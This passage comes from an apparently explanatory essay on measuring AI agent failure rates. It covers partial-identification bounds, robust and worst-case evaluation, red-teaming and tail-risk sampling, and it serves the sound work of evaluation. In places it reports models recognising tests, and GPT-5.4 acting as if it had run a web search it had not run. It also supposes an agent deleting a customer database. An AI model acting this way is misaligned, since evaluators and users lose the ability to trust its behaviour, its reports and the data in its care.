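The company also has written instructions, which rule out some intents without always settling on one. Let $I$ be the set of intended outcomes that the record allows for a task. The smallest and largest losses the agent could have incurred on that task are

$$L_{\text{low}} = \min_{y^* \in I} L(Y, y^*), \qquad L_{\text{high}} = \max_{y^* \in I} L(Y, y^*)$$

and averaging them over tasks gives bounds on the gap:

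$$E[L_{\text{low}}] \le \Delta \le E[L_{\text{high}}]$$

Molinari gives this formula for interval data, such as surveys that record a person's income only as a bracket, and it applies directly to losses. When a task has a verdict, its lowest and highest possible losses are equal. If the record has no information about a task, they are 0 and 1, so the earlier bounds are a special case.

The company's low total is 85, which is the 70 misses from verdicts plus the 15 tasks whose outcomes fail under every reading of the instructions. Adding the 165 open tasks gives the high total of 250. The gap is therefore between 8.5% and 25%.

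By using the instructions, the company narrowed the bounds from 30 points wide to 16.5 without assuming anything about why reviewers skipped tasks. But it had to assume that whoever read the instructions thought of every meaning the principal could have intended. If they overlooked one, some of the 15 clear misses may be successes.

The formula also treats each task's intent as unrelated to the others. Suppose 60 of the 165 open tasks depend on whether "next Friday" means the coming Friday or the one after, and the agent chose the coming Friday 40 times and the later one 20 times. The formula allows anything from 0 to 60 misses on these tasks. But if the principal always means the same thing by the phrase, there were either 20 misses or 40, and the bounds on the gap tighten to 10.5% and 23%. An evaluator who believes the principal is consistent should use these tighter bounds, because 8.5%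 to 25% is then no longer sharp.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Most people would doubt that every unjudged task missed, or that none did. The company can rule out these extremes by limiting $m$.

If reviewers tend to skip awkward tasks, unjudged tasks miss at least as often as judged ones, so $m$ is at least 10% and the gap is between 10% and 37%. Economists often assume that one group's average is higher than another's because, as Obradovic notes, they can often defend the assumption on economic or intuitive grounds. But that intuition can be wrong. When feedback is voluntary, dissatisfied users may be the ones who respond, as Morandi and Viswanathan assumed in their simulations. Unjudged tasks would then miss less often than judged ones, and the gap would be between 7% and 10%.

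The company could also assume that unjudged tasks miss at most twice as often as judged ones. That caps $m$ at 20% and puts the gap between 7% and 13%. With both assumptions, the gap is between 10% and 13%.

| Assumption about unjudged tasks | Verdicts only | Verdicts and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% | 8.5% to 25% |
| They miss at least as often as judged tasks | 10% to 37% | 10% to 25% |
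| They miss at most twice as often | 7% to 13% | 8.5% to 13% |
| Both | 10% to 13% | 10% to 13% |
| They miss exactly as often | 10% | 10% |

Almost all of the fall in the upper bound comes from the assumption "at most twice as often", so a sceptical manager should ask why the limit is twice and not three times. Dominitz and Manski discuss the same difficulty in election polling, where they limit how far non-respondents' preferences can differ from respondents'. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but under 1.4% of the people approached had responded. With no assumption about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If non-respondents differed from respondents by at most five points, it would have been between about 49% and 59%, which still doesn't settle whether he had a majority.

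Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters might find a credible limit by following up non-respondents and comparing past polls with election results. They add that past evidence is useful only if conditions have stayed reasonably stable. The company has no equivalent of an election to reveal every intent, but it could have the principal judge all the skipped tasks in an earlier batch and see how much more often they missed the intended outcome than the tasks judged at the time. The result might not apply to a new version of the agent or a new team of reviewers.

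Another option is to ask how large the limit could be before the decision changes. If unjudged tasks miss at most $k$ times as often as judged ones, the upper bound from verdicts alone is $7 + 3k$ per cent. A company that would withdraw the agent at 12 per cent can keep it as long as $k$ is below about 1.7. Managers can debate whether 1.7 is plausible without agreeing on a value for $k$.

*Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a study of whether voting is habit-forming by gradually relaxing one of its assumptions. The original researchers used a randomised get-out-the-vote campaign and assumed that it affected later turnout only by getting people to vote the first time. Once the reanalysis allowed for even a slight direct effect of the campaign on later turnout, the data no longer supported the claim that voting is habit-forming.

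Sometimes the data contradict an assumption. Cooper and colleagues found such a contradiction in a study of bombing in Vietnam, which relied on a kind of assumption that many researchers consider untestable. The company's 15 clear misses likewise rule out the assumption that misses were less than half as common among unjudged tasks as among judged ones.

Variation in the share of tasks judged can also narrow the bounds. In the earlier example, reviewers judge 60% of tasks in busy weeks and 90% in quiet ones, and find misses in 4.8% and 11.7% of all tasks respectively. With no assumption about the unjudged tasks, the gap is between 4.8% and 44.8% in busy weeks and between 11.7% and 21.7% in quiet ones. If the agent gets the same mix of work in both, its true gap is also the same and must lie in both ranges, so it is between 11.7% and 21.7%. This range excludes the 10% that the company gets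 by dropping unjudged tasks, and unlike the selection model's estimate, it doesn't depend on a normal curve.

The quiet weeks determine both ends of that range, but the narrowest interval doesn't always determine even one. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients have survival rates between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and both ends come from the two widest intervals.

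### Manski's argument about credibility

The table illustrates a trade-off that Manski named the Law of Decreasing Credibility in his 2003 book. The more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. The company can report exactly 10%, but its audience then has to believe that reviewers' reasons for skipping tasks were unrelated to how those tasks turned out.

When one assumption implies another, the law is close to a truism. "Exactly as often" implies "at most twice as often", so the first can't be more likely to be true than the second. The law doesn't rank assumptions when neither implies the other, as with "at least as often" and "at most twice as often", and it gives no rule for when to stop adding assumptions. Manski admits that credibility is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as believable and "believable" as credible.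 He advises starting with assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, reporting what follows from them, and then openly strengthening them.

Bounds give people who disagree something they can all accept, which Manski's 1995 book called a domain of consensus. A manager who trusts the reviewers and a manager who suspects them of dodging hard cases will disagree about the 10% estimate, but both can accept bounds of 8.5% to 25%. If each reports their own point estimate instead, they produce what he calls "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

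His 1995 book also argued that researchers often choose the stronger assumptions because the scientific community rewards strong and novel findings and the public rewards simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. These rewards tempt researchers to assume more than they can defend. Developers who publish evaluations of their own AI systems presumably face a similar temptation, and more so because a low misalignment estimate helps sales.

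Manski mainly criticises the assumption that data are missing at random, which he considers rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Statisticians reply that the more background facts an analyst records, the more likely those facts are to account for any difference between observed and missing cases. Dominitz and Manski trace this argument to Donald Rubin. It should appeal to AI evaluators, who often have a complete log of what the agent did.

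But controlling for extra facts can make an estimate worse. Suppose a lottery decides which tasks the principal reviews, so verdicts are missing at random. The log also records whether anyone reopened a task, which happens whenever the principal reviews it or the outcome causes trouble. Among reopened tasks, the judged ones miss 10% of the time, the same rate as tasks overall. The unjudged ones were reopened only because the outcome caused trouble, and most of them probably miss. An analyst who controls for reopening and treats the two kinds of reopened task as alike will underestimate the gap, although averaging the lottery verdicts would have given the right answer. Manski pointed out in a 2007 book that data can be missing at random given some facts but not given those facts plus another.

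He also rejects simplicity as a reason to favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity may be a good reason to prefer one algorithm over another, but he knows of no serious grounds for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The hypothesis that the unjudged tasks are just like the judged ones is very simple, but that is little reason to believe the company's reviewers behaved that way.

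### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Wide intervals look most discouraging when the company wants to choose between two agents. Suppose it runs a rival agent on the same 1,000 tasks, and the principal judges both agents' outcomes on the same 700. The current agent misses 70 and the rival misses 50. With no assumption about the other 300, the current agent's gap is between 7% and 37% and the rival's is between 5% and 35%. Subtracting one interval from the other puts the difference anywhere from 28 points in the current agent's favour to 32 points in the rival's.

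That subtraction is far too cautious because it allows for tasks on which both agents produced the same outcome but only one failed to do what the principal wanted. If the outcomes coincide on 240 of the 300 unjudged tasks, then on each of those tasks either both agents did what the principal wanted or both failed. Only the other 60 tasks can affect the difference, and they can move it by at most six points either way. The rival's advantage is therefore 2 points plus or minus 6, an interval from −4 to 8 that is 12 points wide.

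More generally, the evaluator compares the agents' losses task by task, under one intent at a time. For the current agent's outcome $Y_A$ and the rival's outcome $Y_B$, let

$$D(y^*) = L(Y_A, y^*) - L(Y_B, y^*)$$

Each task has a smallest and a largest value of $D(y^*)$ over the intents that the record allows. Averaging the smallest values across tasks gives the lower bound on the difference between the gaps, and averaging the largest values gives the upper bound.

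The instructions also help here. Suppose they settle 45 of the 60 tasks on which the agents differed: both outcomes are acceptable on 30, only the rival's on 12, and only the current agent's on 3. The rival then has 29 fewer misses, give or take the 15 tasks still open, so its gap is between 1.4 and 4.4 points lower. The company can conclude that the rival did better on these 1,000 tasks, although it doesn't know either agent's gap to within 10 points.

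An AI evaluator can often give two agents the same task from the same starting point, and it seems wasteful not to. Economists who study the effects of treatments can seldom make this kind of comparison, because each person receives only one treatment. Molinari shows that, without further assumptions, the best they can do for an average treatment effect is to subtract the separate intervals for the two treatments, and that the result always includes zero. Two agents' outcomes count as the same only if they match in everything the principal cares about. If both agents write the same report but one also emails a draft to a client, the company can't treat their outcomes as the same.

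### Sampling error in the bounds

So far the company has treated its percentages as exact. If it regards the 1,000 tasks as a random sample of the agent's work, the ends of the 7% to 37% range are estimates, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that a confidence interval for a partially identified quantity can be designed to contain either the whole identified set or only the true value in 95% of samples. To cover the whole set, the company extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 5.4% to 40.0%. To cover only the true gap, 1.64 standard errors are enough, and the interval is 5.7% to 39.5%.

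The smaller multiplier works because the true gap can't be near both ends of a wide range. If the gap is 37%, the company's estimate of the upper end could be too low, but its estimate of the lower end has practically no chance of exceeding 37%, so all of the 5% risk of error is on one side. As Stoye (2007) puts it in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, a 90% interval for the identified set is a 95% interval for the quantity itself.

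That reasoning breaks down when very few verdicts are missing. The two ends are then so close that the truth can be near both, and 1.64 standard errors cover it only about 90% of the time. The interval would also behave absurdly, becoming shorter when the company lost a verdict or two. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier $C$ depend on the width of the identified set:

$$\Phi\left(C + \frac{w}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95$$

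Here $w$ is the estimated width, $\sigma$ is the larger of the two standard errors, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. When $w$ is zero, $C$ is 1.96, as in an ordinary confidence interval. $C$ falls to about 1.68 when $w$ equals $\sigma$ and approaches 1.64 as $w$ grows.

Stoye found that Imbens and Manski's proof assumed, without their noticing, that the estimate of the width becomes extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. An average with missing data meets this condition, because if no verdicts are ever missing, none are missing from the sample and the estimated width is exactly zero. The condition can fail when the two bounds come from separate calculations, and the estimated lower bound may even exceed the upper one. Stoye's alternative method allows for this. If the lower estimate is too far above the upper one, the method returns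 an empty interval, which is evidence against the assumptions.

Sampling error hardly matters to the company while the range is 30 points wide, but it matters much more once the company adds assumptions that narrow the range. If the miss rate on unjudged tasks is between one and two times the rate on judged tasks, the estimated range is 10% to 13%, but a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 8.1% to 15.4%. More than half of that width is sampling error, so more ordinary verdicts would now be useful.

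Readers who want a single measure of uncertainty can combine the two sources. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, propose a total margin of error that includes both statistical imprecision and the possible bias from nonresponse. They derive it first for a pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents, then for one who can bound their preferences.

### Finding bounds by linear programming

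The company can work out the bounds by hand when there is one missing quantity and a couple of limits. That becomes difficult when tasks differ in type and severity and the assumptions link them. A computer can then find the bounds by solving a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy limits on other weighted sums.

Suppose 200 of the unjudged tasks are routine and 100 are complex, and a miss costs $50 on a routine task and $500 on a complex one. Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers of routine and complex misses among them. If the company accepts both assumptions about the miss rate, there are between 30 and 60 of these misses in all. If it also assumes that complex tasks miss at most three times as often as routine ones, $y$ is at most $1.5x$. The highest possible cost is the solution to

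$$\text{maximise } 50x + 500y \quad \text{subject to } 30 \le x + y \le 60,\; y \le 1.5x,\; x, y \ge 0$$

The maximum cost is $19,200, from 24 routine misses and 36 complex ones. The minimum is $1,500, from 30 routine misses. Without the assumption about complex tasks, the maximum would be $30,000. So even when a company has narrowed its gap to between 10% and 13%, the highest possible cost of the unjudged misses may still be more than ten times the lowest.

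Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the no-assumption bounds by solving a pair of linear programs. They study customer ratings, where the unknowns are the response rates among customers who would give one star, two stars and so on. If 10% of all customers leave a one-star rating and half of those who would give one star respond, then 20% of all customers would give one star. The programs use the reciprocals of the response rates as variables because the average rating is a linear function of the reciprocals but not of the rates. The solutions give every customer who didn't respond the lowest rating for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound, just as in the argument by hand. This formulation lets an evaluator add further evidence as constraints, as Chen and colleagues do with measurements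 from language models.

For problems that aren't linear, Cooper and colleagues build on a program called autobounds. It takes a question about cause and effect, a diagram of what may influence what, any further assumptions, and the data, then searches for the highest and lowest answers consistent with all of them. An analyst can drop an assumption and rerun the search. However, the number of possibilities grows very quickly as the diagram gets more complicated.

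Sampling error is also harder to handle in these cases. Each bound is often the largest or smallest of several estimates, and a small change in the data can change which estimate that is. The bootstrap, a standard technique that re-estimates a quantity on many resampled copies of the data, can then produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Cooper et al. and Chen et al. both re-estimate the bounds on many smaller subsamples instead.

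### The objection that bounds only restate ignorance

A manager who asks how often the agent fails and hears "between 7% and 37%" may feel that the evaluator hasn't answered. Elzayn et al. (2026) make a similar complaint about bounds that assume only that an outcome has a minimum and a maximum. They write that in practice these bounds are often wide and may not be very informative about the quantity of interest. Manski quotes a related objection from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who observes that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as possible when they could be "believing the most we are entitled to by the evidence we have".

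The complaint that bounds are too wide to be informative is fair for a lot of AI data. In the logs that Nam and colleagues studied, developers rated about 0.6% of turns. Even if every rating were correct, the no-assumption interval would be 99.4 percentage points wide, so it would barely narrow down the failure rate. Nearly all the information in a narrower interval would have to come from assumptions about the unrated turns. The same is true of a single estimate from such data, but its reliance on assumptions is easier to overlook.

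The company is in a better position because its records exclude any gap below 8.5% or above 25%, so it can reject a supplier's claim that the agent fails on 5% of tasks. The width of the range also helps the company decide what to do next. Judging each of the 165 open tasks narrows the range by 0.1 points, so judging 60 of them would narrow it from 16.5 points to 10.5. The company would learn far more by judging 60 tasks picked at random from all 300 unjudged tasks.

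Dominitz and Manski accept that caution can go too far. They suggest the word "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information, which they consider a mistake, as they do false certainty. By that standard, 7% to 37% is a poor final answer for a company whose instructions already show that 120 of the unjudged tasks succeeded. But Dominitz and Manski say the widest bounds are not nihilistic when researchers have little idea why data are missing. The right width therefore depends on what the evaluator knows about how the tasks were reviewed, so two evaluators with the same verdicts may reasonably report different ranges.

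A statistician might still object that an interval rules out every value outside it and doesn't distinguish among those inside. If the company assumes that unjudged tasks miss at most twice as often as judged ones, it admits a ratio of 1.99 and excludes 2.01, though surely nobody knows the limit that precisely. A Bayesian would use a probability distribution over the possible ratios that tapers off gradually. Dominitz and Manski reply that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one such distribution over another, so the extra detail gives a false impression of knowledge. This seems right for a company that has never looked at a skipped task. It's less convincing for one that has reviewed several earlier batches and seen the ratio vary between, say, 1.1 and 1.6, since those results are evidence about which ratios are likely. Even then, the bounds would show how much of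 the Bayesian's answer came from the verdicts and how much from the chosen distribution.

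## The case for worst-case and robust evaluation

A miss rate doesn't measure how bad the misses are. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks end in ordinary misses that cost the company $50 each to fix, and one in 10,000 ends with the agent deleting a customer database, at a cost of $2 million. The ordinary misses cost an average of $5 per task, and the deletions cost an average of $200. An agent with twice as many ordinary misses but no deletions would cost the company only $10 per task. But a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no deletions, so the company would probably choose the agent that deletes databases.

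Weighting each miss by its severity solves this in principle, and a gap defined as an average loss allows such weights. But the weights only help if the evaluator sees a deletion or can otherwise estimate its probability. Some losses, such as a death or a bankruptcy, are also so final that good results on other tasks can't make up for them.

Rare failures matter more as use grows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average.

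There are also reasons to expect the worst behaviour where there is least testing. Developers fix the failures their tests reveal, so the remaining failures tend to be in situations they didn't test, and malicious users look for them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. This shows that the model could tell the difference, but not that it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

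"Worst case" can mean the worst input anyone might give the agent, the worst mix of inputs, the worst answer the model might randomly give to a single input, or the worst outcome under any reading of an instruction whose intended meaning nobody recorded. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so evaluators have to say which one they are using.

### What an adversarial search proves

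Adversarial testers, or red teams, search for inputs on which a system fails. A single such input, if they have judged it correctly, disproves any claim that the system never fails. No number of successful random trials could prove that claim.

However, the search doesn't measure how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. Suppose a tester tries 500 prompts and the agent fails on 50. That 10% applies to the tester's prompts, many of which the tester wrote because earlier ones had nearly caused a failure. Ordinary users might send prompts like these once in ten tasks or once in a billion. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester would need to know how likely users are to send each prompt, which the search doesn't require. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

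An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can miss a behaviour because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst one. A search can also find failures too rare to occur in practice.

### The worst mix of tasks

Distributionally robust evaluation asks how badly a system would do if the mix of inputs changed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the answer as the worst average performance over all subpopulations of a given size, where recorded attributes determine who belongs to each one. In terms of loss, for a minimum share $\alpha$ of the tasks, the evaluator computes

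$$\max_{S:\,P(S)\ge\alpha} E[L \mid S]$$

Suppose the company's 700 judged tasks consist of 350 emails with 14 misses, 210 spreadsheets with 21 misses, and 140 bookings with 35 misses. The overall miss rate is 10%. If the evaluator can choose any 40% of the tasks by type, the worst choice is all the bookings and 140 of the spreadsheets, with an expected miss rate of 17.5%. The worst 20% is the bookings alone, which have a miss rate of 25%.

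The restriction to recorded attributes matters because an evaluator who could choose tasks by their outcomes would put all 70 misses in a subpopulation of their own and report a miss rate of 100%. The same method would give 100% for any agent that sometimes misses.

The evaluator can also hold part of the mix fixed. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a method that lets some variables shift while others keep their original distribution. If the company expects its customers to change but not the tasks they request, it could use this method to find the worst mix of customers within each type of task.

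The worst mix also depends on the loss. If a booking miss costs $20 and a spreadsheet miss costs $500, bookings have the highest miss rate, but their misses cost only $5 per task on average, compared with $50 for spreadsheets. A company that chose the worst mix by miss rate would prepare for the wrong one. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) similarly reports that, for models whose predictions guide resource allocation, choosing the worst case by a general measure such as accuracy risked understating how bad the resulting decisions could be.

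All these calculations reweight tasks that the company has already judged, so they can't show how the agent would do on a kind of task missing from the records.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply the next time. Angell and colleagues measured this with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

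| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is a worst case over random answers, so it is extremely sensitive to errors by the AI judge that labelled them. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo is somewhat reassuring because, if false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. But it may have made more mistakes on models that write differently, and Angell and colleagues list judge error among their study's limitations.

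Because a model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, the worst possible answer is nearly always terrible. The useful quantity is the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. They draw answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to a request $c$ from an altered version of the model, $q$, in which harmful answers are more common. They then weight each one by how much likelier it was under the original model, $p$:

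$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i; c)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives the same answer once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful, which adds up to 0.05 failures in 500 samples, the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In tests where brute-force sampling was also feasible, importance sampling matched it with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

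The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low in a single run if the altered model seldom produces the kinds of harm that the original does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

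A stricter method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible answers and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. Any harmful answers they miss could only add to this sum, so the true probability can't be lower. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. With the same amount of computation, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million.

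The interval from four in 10 million to 5.2% is wide, like the bounds on the company's gap. More computing would narrow this interval, but it would not supply the company's missing verdicts. The proof also depends on the definition of harm. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases, so they proved a minimum probability that one of those phrases would appear.

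### From one prompt to many

The probability of a harmful answer to one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator therefore needs to know how risk varies across the prompts people will send.

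Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast this from a small test. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

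with $C$ and $\beta$ fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The left-hand side falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in $n$, one query in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

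When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, although a factor of ten could easily change a decision about release. Most of the experiments tracked a particular harmful sentence or keyword because its probability took little compute to calculate. They also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt.

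Eshra and colleagues define the distribution of prompts explicitly. They generate prompts of about 40 tokens (words or fragments of words) from random numbers, and estimate how often a model responds with at least 20,000 tokens or with extreme repetition. To reach rare cases they work in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. They then sampled prompts that led to responses at least that long, and the longest tenth of those responses had at least 1,719 tokens. A third stage raised the threshold to 8,118, and about a third of the responses beyond that reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

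$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.03\%$$

They needed 3,700 responses for this estimate. Direct sampling would have produced only about one response of 20,000 tokens among that many.

The estimates depend heavily on how the researchers generate the prompts. When they switched from one prompt distribution to another, the estimated chance of an overlong response from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that those prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary use.

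The same caution applies to formal guarantees. *BEAVER* (2025) combines proven bounds for individual prompts with random sampling of prompts. In a privacy test, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of adversarial contexts are risky for each of five models. This bound is rigorous for the bank of adversarial contexts that its researchers assembled, but a different bank could give a different figure.

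### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI takes its prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues start with recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's actual conversations to check the forecasts made from the replacements. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

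The simulation estimates average rates, not a worst case, but it shows how much less accurate an evaluator's predictions can be when they test only on difficult prompts. OpenAI also has an evaluation made up of such prompts, taken from real use, that had previously caused misbehaviour. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation was right in 92% of comparable cases.

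The predicted rates were also close to the actual rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). However, the simulation did not beat a forecast that GPT-5.4 would repeat the previous model's rates, mainly because many of the rates hardly changed. It beat that forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

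The simulation also made one large error, underestimating how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect that such differences arose mainly because they generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since corrected.

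OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing red teaming and targeted analysis of tail risks. One possible extension is to oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for answers.

The validation is also limited because the same kind of grader produces both the forecast and the rate used to check it. If the grader missed half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, both rates would be half the true rate and the forecast would look perfect. Williams and colleagues say their rates describe the output of their measurement procedure, which may be imperfect.

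### The worst reading of an unrecorded intent

Evaluators sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Broadwater collected 100 answers to each of 90 risky prompts and calculated failure rates under three definitions, each broader than the last.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
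|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Also answers that should have been refusals | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Also gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

If nobody recorded which definition the principal had in mind, the worst-case failure rates are 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.5% for the other model. But GPT-OSS-20B fails less often under all three definitions, so an evaluator can rank the models without knowing which definition the principal meant.

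This version of the worst case is the upper bound from partial identification. For the company's 1,000 tasks, worst-case evaluation gives a gap of 25%, while partial identification also gives the lower bound of 8.5%. The lower bound matters if the company is comparing its agent with a human team that misses 15% of the time, because the 25% alone would make the agent look clearly worse.

### Known verdicts and missing ones

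The other methods treat the verdict on each outcome as known, or at least available on request. They leave something else uncertain.

| Study | What varies | What supplies the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Random answers to one prompt | Mostly a list of phrases |
| Angell and colleagues | Random answers to a set of requests | An AI judge |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries from one distribution | Mostly a chosen sentence or keyword |
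| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts from a constructed distribution | A count of tokens or a repetition score |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies in recent conversations | An AI grader |

Tests based on counting tokens leave little doubt about whether a result is correct. So do the tests in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which use school mathematics problems with known answers. For a model that made no mistakes in a million cases, the paper reports an upper limit of about 5 errors per million. It is often much harder to determine whether an agent did what its principal wanted.

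Suppose the company runs 3,000 trials of its agent to check for serious failures, and the principal judges every one and finds none. If the trials are independent and representative, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate $u$ at which a run of 3,000 successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-u)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad u \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same rule of $3/n$, which implies that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure. An evaluator can reduce that number by proving that failure is impossible on most inputs. If a proof covers all but 1% of inputs, the evaluator needs only a hundredth as many trials, all drawn from that 1%. For the company, a permission setting that prevents the agent from deleting databases could give more assurance than any feasible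 number of tests.

Now suppose the principal judged only 2,100 of the 3,000 trials and still found no failures. With no assumption about the other 900, all of them could have failed, so the upper bound is 30%, or about 31% after allowing for sampling error. An evaluator who dropped the 900 would report an upper bound of 0.14%, which is more than 200 times lower.

With ten times as many trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.01% if every trial had a verdict, but would stay at about 30% if the same share of verdicts were missing. Even a few missing verdicts matter when failures are rare. If the principal had judged all but three of the original 3,000 trials, counting those three as failures would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.26%. An evaluator needs verdicts on more than 999 of every 1,000 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 without making assumptions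 about the unjudged trials.

Better sampling methods don't solve this problem either. Importance sampling could find rare failures more efficiently among the prompts from the 2,100 judged trials, but someone would still have to recognise them as failures. Complete verdicts on 3,000 ordinary tasks wouldn't show how the agent behaves when someone attacks it. An evaluator who faces both problems has to combine the two kinds of bound.

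### From a point estimate to a worst case

Most people will find an upper bound of 30% after 2,100 successes far too pessimistic, but 0.14% may be too optimistic. Sensitivity analysis covers the range between them by starting with an assumption strong enough to give a single answer and then gradually relaxing it.

Dorn and Yap (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, give a general version. They compare the distribution of outcomes that an analyst observed with the one that the analyst would need to get the right answer, and limit the ratio between them:

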